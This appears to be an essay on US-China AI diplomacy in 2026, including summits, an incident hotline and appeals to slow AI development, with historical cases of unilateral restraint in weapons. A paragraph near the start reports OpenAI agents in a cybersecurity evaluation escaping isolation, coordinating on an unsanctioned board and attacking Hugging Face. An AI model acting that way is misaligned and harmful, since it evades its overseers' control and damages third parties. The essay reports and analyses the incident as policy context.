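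Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. For AI, the main result seems to have been an intention to talk. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels.

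In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Earlier warnings had mostly described what AI might do in the future, but in this case a company had lost control of its own systems and they had attacked another company.

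On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of that automation. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). It later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wanted the government to make a slowdown possible in case they needed one, but were not yet asking for one.

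The signatories described the problem in terms close to those of game theory, writing that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" that the world might need ways to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Hunters with common knowledge that all of them would stay at their posts would catch the stag. But a letter from employees can only create common knowledge about what employees think, so Beijing could learn very little from it about what Washington would do.

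On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had left Anthropic, published a widely circulated post claiming that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, according to Forlini (2026) in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. Four days later Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing so quickly since the summer.

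Amodei also called for the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit." He said they should at least agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both backed a slowdown. Altman added that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. He was trying to make cooperation more attractive to them personally rather than make them more afraid.

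### How Washington and Beijing heard the appeal

Trump rejected the idea at once. He did so three times in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). On 14 September he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that he also described a "SICK conspiracy" and said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies."

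He made two arguments. One is that the winner takes everything, so a government must be more afraid before it will pause. The other is that American law can already deal with any danger. If the threat is misconduct by American companies, prosecutors can handle it and the United States has nothing to gain from a deal with China. A warning that makes Trump more afraid of AI might therefore lead him to threaten a company rather than negotiate with Xi.

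China's response was ambiguous. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI. Forlini took this as a rejection of the slowdown. But Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents the remark as a response both to the executives' appeals and to Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Guo may have objected mainly to the description of China as the threat. A week earlier, his ministry had confirmed that the two governments were in contact about AI (Shao and Feng, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, 2026).

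Others in Asia were blunter. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing" published just as Chinese models were closing the gap. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to shift the technological balance of power and did not need American permission to speed up or slow down. American critics also suspected Amodei's commercial motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

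Amodei may still have been right about the danger, and he may have sincerely wanted a slowdown even though his company was ahead and stood to benefit from one. But a government that couldn't check his warning for itself had to judge it partly by who was giving it, and that included considering his company's interest in a slowdown.

Amodei made the difficulty worse by pairing the speed limit with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. By Jervis's reasoning, the restrictions might make the American government more willing to slow down, because it would feel surer of its lead. But in Beijing, they make a speed limit look like a way to preserve that lead.

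The worked example shows roughly how an unequal deal changes the assurance each state needs. With perceived harm at 25 and the benefits of a joint limit split equally, each state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to do the same. If the limit instead locks in an American lead, the United States might get three quarters of the benefits and China one quarter. In Aldana's formulas a state keeps its share even if its rival races, so the United States would then need less assurance than before, while China would need to be about 67 percent sure of American restraint. A deal that favors the leader is therefore riskier for the follower, who also has less reason to trust whoever proposed it.

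The same message was received somewhat better at the United Nations. On 23 September, Amodei and Altman told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, then developing ways to verify them, and then creating a global alert system, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who had co-chaired a UN scientific panel on AI, called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control," and Pakistan's foreign minister made a similar plea. But Pakistan also warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology," essentially the same objection China had raised to chip controls.

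People who had seen an incident up close still disagreed about what to do next. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that when his staff tried to use closed American models to fight off OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. He concluded that the greater risk was a few companies and countries controlling AI. Knopf would call this a disagreement over inferential learning, because Delangue, Altman and Amodei accepted the same facts but drew different policy conclusions from them.

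### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns in New York on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. At the meeting, however, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

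Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table compares these accounts with what each side reported after the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next exchange "by November"; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next exchange "in November"; a channel for "AI incidents" |
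| Shenzhen, November | Trump spoke of agreed guardrails; Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions | Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control |

The September accounts match on substance but differ in vocabulary. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," yet the Chinese text kept "AI." "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the dialogue is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the sense of machines that far exceed human ability.

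The September agreement left most of the details open. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

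By China's count, the two governments have held one round of the dialogue. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the trade consultations just before the summit, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Both governments' references to the "next" exchange fit that count. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, so this was a first only for the current series. EconoTimes still described the November round as due on 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but there seems to be no public record of a separate round by early December.

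Bessent had described an ambitious agenda for it. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems."

Accounts of the Shenzhen summit differ more than those of the Washington one. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails." Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), quotes Trump as saying "joint guardrails," a phrase he gave no details about. Bessent later added that the leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI.

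China's account, published in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks, while Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

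### Words, channels and chips

Trump's language clearly changed. In September he would accept no guardrail except a clever president, but in November he said that he and Xi had agreed on some guardrails. Xi's language is weaker evidence of change. Roytburg noticed that Xi's line about human control echoed what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, but the phrase was Chinese policy before any of the 2026 warnings. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same words in October 2023.

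The incident channel is new, but it would not make a speed limit much easier to keep. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the delay before a rival learns of hidden progress undermines pacing. The channel covers accidents, not progress, so a government could use it faithfully while secretly racing. Sharing methods for testing models would help more, because inspectors could later use them.

Neither government has announced, as part of these talks, a limit on the size, speed or release of its companies' models, or a cut in its own AI spending. American chip policy moved further from cooperation on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, when the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese users can rent. The day after the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because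 it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition."

Companies have promised more than governments have. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles, including outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. Such evaluators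 could shorten the delay that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a company that slows down voluntarily can change its mind, and its restraint does not bind its government or its foreign rivals.

### Why the talks happened

The appeals did not start the contacts between the United States and China on AI. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two countries planned an AI dialogue (Asia Times, 2026), a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 7 September that the two governments were in contact, the day before Coxon's post and five days before Amodei's essay. Amodei asked the Security Council for an alert system on 23 September, three days after American and Chinese officials discussed an alert channel.

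The appeals could still have made AI more prominent at the September summit. Trump had noticed them, since he attacked them repeatedly, and he then said that AI would be a big topic of his meeting with Xi. The governments agreed on a hotline, though the executives had asked for a slowdown. This would resemble Knopf's finding that nuclear freeze protesters got talks onto the agenda sooner but had little influence over the terms.

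The incidents fit both the timing and the terms better. Mythos Preview came a month before the Beijing summit, and the Hugging Face break-in came in the same month as the first report of a planned dialogue. A channel for warning a rival about an AI incident is also a sensible response to agents that escape from a test and attack another company. If such agents reached a Chinese bank or power grid, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack, which fits Bessent's concern about a misunderstanding. However, neither government has publicly said that a particular incident led it to seek talks, and the intention to talk dates from May, before the break-in.

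Fear of misuse by criminals and terrorists would lead to much the same channel. Before the September summit, Chen expected the leaders to discuss how to stop non-state groups from using AI to attack financial systems or critical infrastructure, "which neither country wants to see." A terrorist with a powerful model threatens both countries, whichever is ahead. Their governments therefore have a reason to cooperate against third parties even while racing as hard as they can, but this shared fear gives neither a reason to slow down.

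Unlike the other causes, the trade truce explains why economic officials ran the talks. The Chinese commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the earlier summits, alongside tariff reductions and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. Two leaders who wanted to show progress had reason to include a dialogue that required no concessions from them. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry also tied AI exchanges to the wider relationship, calling them integral to the vision of strategic stability (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

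The incidents and the fear of misuse probably did most to shape the channel, while the truce made it politically possible. The appeals probably contributed least to the decision to talk. Each government also suspected the other's motives. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Critics of Amodei thought Americans wanted a slowdown because their lead was vanishing. When each side sees an offer of restraint as weakness or a trick, the offer does little to build the trust that a Stag Hunt requires.

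### Whether it was a real shift

The Trump administration's position changed considerably after early 2025, when it revoked Biden's order on AI. By November 2026 it had set up a dialogue about AI risks with its main rival, China. It had also agreed to warn China about accidents, and it expected the two countries to compare ways of testing models before release. Trump had publicly taken credit for agreeing to guardrails that he had recently ridiculed. A change of president could explain the American reversal of 2025, but it can't explain this shift, because Trump was in office throughout.

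Small steps can also help before anyone agrees to a limit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups for helping to stop disputes from escalating. Officials who meet regularly may learn how worried the other side is. If Washington and Beijing are in a Perceptual Dilemma, in which each privately wants restraint but doubts that the other does, that knowledge could be more useful than another warning.

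The case against a real shift is that neither government had to give anything up to take these steps. Two states have reason to want an incident channel in all four games, including Deadlock, because even states committed to racing would rather not fight a war over an accident. The channel is therefore not evidence of which game Washington and Beijing are in. It could even make racing more tolerable by lowering the perceived harm of a catastrophe. In the worked example, a drop from 21 to 19 would move the two states from a Stag Hunt back to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

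When the governments had to choose, they chose to compete. Washington tightened chip controls days before a friendly summit, and Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini in September that the two countries still had no baseline agreement on which models to test and how. Trump still seems to believe that whoever wins AI wins everything, despite the warnings, incidents and summits. Perceived harm may well have risen in both capitals, but the evidence so far suggests that both governments still want to race, but more safely. At a fourth meeting, due in Miami in mid-December, they could define what counts as an incident or agree on a common test. Either would commit them to more than they have accepted so far.

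## Giving up a weapon first: biological weapons in 1969 and anti-satellite tests in 2022

In the 2026 talks, neither the United States nor China offered to limit its own AI development before the other did. A state can hold back first, in the hope that its rival will feel safer and do the same. The United States did this when it renounced biological weapons in 1969, and again in 2022 when it promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Many countries supported both steps. But the Soviet Union responded to the 1969 renunciation by signing a treaty and secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme, and Russia and China declined to join the 2022 commitment.

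### What a rival can learn from restraint

Unilateral restraint affects a rival's payoffs in two opposite ways. It lowers *L*, the rival's loss from holding back alone, because the rival has less to fear from a state that has given up the weapon. But it may also raise the rival's gain from cheating, because the rival would then be the only one with the weapon.

In the worked example at *h* = 25, a gesture that cuts the other side's *L* from 4 to 1 is enough to make it hold back whatever the first state does. Suppose the gesture also adds 2 to the other side's gain from racing alone. Racing alone is then worth 2 to it, while mutual restraint is worth only 1.5. Its payoffs are now those of Chicken, and because the first state has already held back, the other side's best reply is to race.

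A gesture can also change what the rival believes about the state making it. Game theorists call an action a costly signal if a sincere state would be willing to take it and an insincere one usually wouldn't, because it would lose too much. Before any gesture, a state in the example needed to be 40 percent sure that its rival was sincere. Suppose it starts at 30 percent, and 90 percent of sincere governments would make a particular gesture. If 80 percent of insincere governments would make it too, the gesture raises the estimate only to about 33 percent. If only 20 percent of them would, the estimate rises to about 66 percent, which is enough.

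An insincere government is less likely to give up something it wants to keep. The rival must also be able to see that the step has happened, and the step must be hard to reverse, or a government could disarm and then rearm the following year. Public promises usually don't meet these conditions, which is one reason Katzke and Futerman doubted that commitments could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. But a sacrifice large enough to convince a rival also leaves the state more exposed if the rival cheats, so governments have good reason to prefer gestures that give up little.

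### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

By the late 1960s the American biological weapons programme was about 25 years old and its scientists were studying 22 microorganisms, according to Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999), the memoir of a senior Soviet weapons scientist. Opponents of the Vietnam War had also begun to protest against chemical and biological weapons, and pickets appeared daily at Fort Detrick, the programme's main research centre, in Maryland.

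In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. Nixon's advisers persuaded him that biological warfare was impractical. On 25 November he renounced the use of "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate," and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He kept the country's chemical weapons, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first.

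The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little need for another way to kill large numbers of people. Poorer countries might have found germ weapons much more useful. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised on the decision, asked why the United States should "pioneer it for other people." He thought the spread of these weapons could only harm the United States. If Nixon's officials saw it the same way, giving up the weapons was their best choice whatever Moscow did.

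*Biological warfare*, a review of the programme's history in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of work had finally succeeded. But he doesn't seem to have regarded this as a great sacrifice. The National Security Archive, which has published declassified papers on the decision, points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned it in his memoirs.

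The United States then sent a costly signal by destroying its stocks while American and foreign journalists watched. About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, and most of Fort Detrick's buildings went to the National Cancer Institute. But the government kept a smaller programme of defensive research, which outsiders could not easily tell from work on new weapons. Nor did it rely on trust, since Kissinger's formal record of the decision, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, included his instruction that the CIA keep watching other states' biological warfare capabilities.

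The step soon seemed to succeed diplomatically. Britain, which had also given up its programme, had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, whereas earlier negotiations had always included chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed this at first but changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, banned developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons, but it had no system of inspections. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the two superpowers removed both on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft.

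### The secret Soviet expansion

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention. The new programme would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and harder to treat. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, several of which could have started producing thousands of tons of weapons within a year of being ordered to. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress that more than 60,000 people worked on the programme at its height.

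Kenneth Alibek was second in command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian half of the programme, before he defected in 1992. His account calls for some caution, because he describes a 1988 meeting to plan how to load anthrax onto intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for such missiles.

Soviet officials have never released the papers that would explain the 1971 decision. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reconstructs it from interviews with former weapons scientists and studies of how Soviet leaders made military decisions. Zilinskas gives a central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon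 and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win support for the programme.

His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues. Some defence ministry officials thought that a country with so many nuclear weapons did not need biological ones. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, because the Americans had apparently concluded the same. If so, the American step made biological weapons seem less useful to some officials in Moscow, but those officials lost the argument.

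Zilinskas also thinks that Soviet planners wanted weapons that adversaries didn't know about and so could not defend against. American restraint would have made such weapons more valuable, which is the second effect in the worked example. The planners may also have had China in mind, and nothing Nixon did about American weapons could have reassured them about China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and many of the scientists believed that China would be the target.

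### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

"We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek writes in *Biohazard*. He joined the programme only in 1975, so he couldn't have witnessed what Soviet leaders thought in 1969, but his account is better evidence of what the programme taught its recruits. When he arrived, a KGB officer told him that the United States had signed the convention too, "and we believe that the Americans are lying." Former scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they all had to attend similar briefings.

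In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a small delegation to former American weapons laboratories and complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. The conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and the building still looked much as the army had left it. The visit came too late to affect the decision to expand the programme, but it shows that closing a laboratory proves little to someone who suspects the work has moved elsewhere.

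Alibek joined a longer inspection in December 1991. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the United States had once made germ weapons, a Soviet colonel stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it really was a water tower. The visit convinced Alibek that the Americans had stopped making them. His superiors attached a summary to the delegation's report claiming that the visit proved the opposite, and used it to argue for continuing Soviet work. Alibek concluded that the most senior officials "must have known all along" that the United States had no serious programme. That is a guess, but it fits Zilinskas's view that military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to win money for weapons.

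The United States had also undermined its own signal. Since 1965 the FBI and the army had been feeding the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme, even as the government prepared to destroy the weapons in front of journalists. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

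Historians have not settled how much damage the deception did. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought it might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the Soviet Union would have cheated anyway but chose anthrax partly because of the false reports. Leitenberg also notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but papers written 15 years after a decision are weak evidence of what caused it.

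Many of the people who worked on the Soviet weapons probably did distrust the United States. It is much less certain that their leaders did, and the leaders had enough other reasons to go ahead. The programme had begun in 1928, long before the American one, so it didn't depend on American behaviour.

The renunciation may still have helped later. After a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government about the Soviet biological weapons programme as many as 15 times in 14 months. They could do so because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty and their own countries had ended their biological weapons programmes. Gorbachev denied everything, but Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. Russia has since withdrawn the admission, and its military laboratories remain closed to outsiders.

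### The pledge not to destroy satellites

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Such a missile launches from the Earth's surface and hits a satellite without first going into orbit. The collision leaves debris that can destroy other satellites. China's test in January 2007 created more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, five months before the American pledge.

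The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. Secure World Foundation's *SWF Applauds US Policy to Commit not to Conduct Destructive ASAT tests* (2022) described it as making official what had been implicit American policy since 2008, when the United States used a missile defence interceptor to destroy a satellite. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States had never announced a plan to field a dedicated weapon of this kind after the Cold War. The country also depended on satellites more than most others did, so it had more to gain from orbits with less debris. The pledge still allowed it to develop such weapons, as long as its tests did not destroy a satellite. The Defense Department strongly supported the pledge.

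Compliance with the anti-satellite pledge is much easier to verify than compliance with the ban on biological weapons was. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties." A government cannot hide a test that destroys a satellite, because other countries can track the debris. The United States could still reverse its policy, since the pledge is only a statement and it destroyed no weapons.

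Six countries followed within six months, beginning with Canada in May. Secure World Foundation's *SWF Releases Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments* (2023) counted 37 countries by November 2023. By about 2025 the foundation counted 37 besides the United States, so the list had almost stopped growing. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

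Promises from Russia, China and India would have mattered most. According to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022), they and the United States are the only countries that have ever tested weapons against satellites. None of the countries that followed the American example in giving up these tests had ever conducted one.

Russia and China had proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* recounts how the United States opposed it for years without offering an alternative. The United States then began to promote rules about behaviour instead of bans on types of weapon. To Russia or China, the pledge could look like a way to limit tests that the United States no longer needed while preserving its other military options in space. Neither country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the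 three years after the pledge. But China had not done so since 2007, so this is weak evidence that the pledge persuaded either country.

### Why states give up what they value least

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Anti-satellite tests, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the United States | Low, because it had nuclear weapons | Low, because it had no plans to test and feared debris |
| Could others see compliance? | They could see stocks destroyed, but could not rule out hidden work | Yes, because a destructive test leaves debris |
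| Who followed | Many countries, through the 1972 convention | 37 countries by about 2025, none of which had conducted such a test |
| Main rivals | The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme | Russia and China made no pledge and voted against the UN resolution |

The visibility of violations seems to have affected how the rivals avoided cooperating. The Soviet Union could sign the convention and cheat because nobody could look inside its laboratories. Russia and China could not have secretly broken a pledge against anti-satellite tests, so they had less to gain from making one. Rivals may therefore be less likely to sign a limit when violations are easy to see, but their signatures are more trustworthy when they do. A limit on very large AI data centres would be like the satellite pledge, while a limit on AI research would be closer to the biological ban,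 because research is easier to hide.

The low value of both weapons creates a selection problem. Governments mostly choose for themselves what to renounce, and they tend to choose what they value least. Nixon's review covered both chemical and biological weapons, but he gave up only the biological stocks and kept the chemical ones. In 2022 the United States gave up a type of test but kept the right to develop the weapon. Cases of unilateral restraint therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if a state gave up something it badly wanted, because states rarely do. The same caution applies to national bans on autonomous weapons.

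The rival can see this too. If the United States would have stopped making germ weapons whatever its intentions toward the Soviet Union, Moscow could learn almost nothing about those intentions from the decision to stop. The decision was like the gesture in the earlier calculation that 80 percent of insincere governments would also make. Destroying the stocks was visible and hard to reverse, but the Americans valued the weapons too little for this to be strong evidence of their intentions.

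Advanced AI is at the other end of the scale, since Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. If the United States gave up a minor military use of AI, China could reasonably treat this as it treated the satellite pledge. If the United States halted its largest training runs, the move would be far more convincing, but China would also gain the most by continuing alone.

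## National and international efforts to ban autonomous weapons

In a 2018 essay, Aldana gave a domestic ban on AI weapons as an example of a one-sided step that might calm a rival. Most campaigners have sought a narrower ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Some governments have promised not to build or use these weapons, and about half the world's countries support a binding treaty or are open to one. But no country with an advanced programme appears to have renounced them, and in November 2026 the United States and Russia blocked the start of treaty negotiations.

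### Promises at home

Belgium went further than most countries. In July 2018 its parliament adopted a resolution asking the government to press for a worldwide ban and to ensure that Belgian forces never used autonomous weapons, which opponents call "killer robots." The resolution was not legally binding. Belgium also had little to give up, so Russia and China could learn almost nothing from its example about what a major military power would sacrifice.

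Britain's policy on autonomous weapons is weaker than it sounds. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But British military doctrine had reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can understand a commander's broader intentions, which no existing weapon could do. A government that defines autonomous weapons this strictly can renounce them without changing its plans. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British definition was out of step with those of other governments.

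The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 regulates how the United States acquires autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences against sudden missile attacks. The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its contract with the Pentagon. The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress, although it must tell Congress when it does.

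### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to a firmer limit. It let the armed forces use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). In February it gave Anthropic an ultimatum, as Grantham-Philips (2026) explained in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. Its threats included invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

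After Anthropic refused, it lost a $200 million contract and the Pentagon labelled it a risk to the military supply chain. A federal judge called this retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties then asked the court to reconsider, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

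The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about the weapons themselves than their dispute suggests. A Pentagon spokesman said that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether a supplier could set the limit. Still, a foreign government watching the dispute would have seen the United States punish one of its own companies rather than accept a contract that restricted autonomous weapons, which is the opposite of the signal Aldana had in mind.

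In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to stop the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to write robust limits into the annual defence bill, which suggests the dispute had not yet produced a law.

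### The campaign and the votes at the United Nations

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. In 2014 governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary weapons. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The members of the CCW decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

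Supporters of a treaty therefore also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but aren't binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes first, and the full Assembly follows some weeks later. The committee results below come from three reports by the campaign Stop Killer Robots: *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

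| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining | Some military powers that did not vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Russia and India against; China and Israel abstained |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Russia against; China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine abstained |
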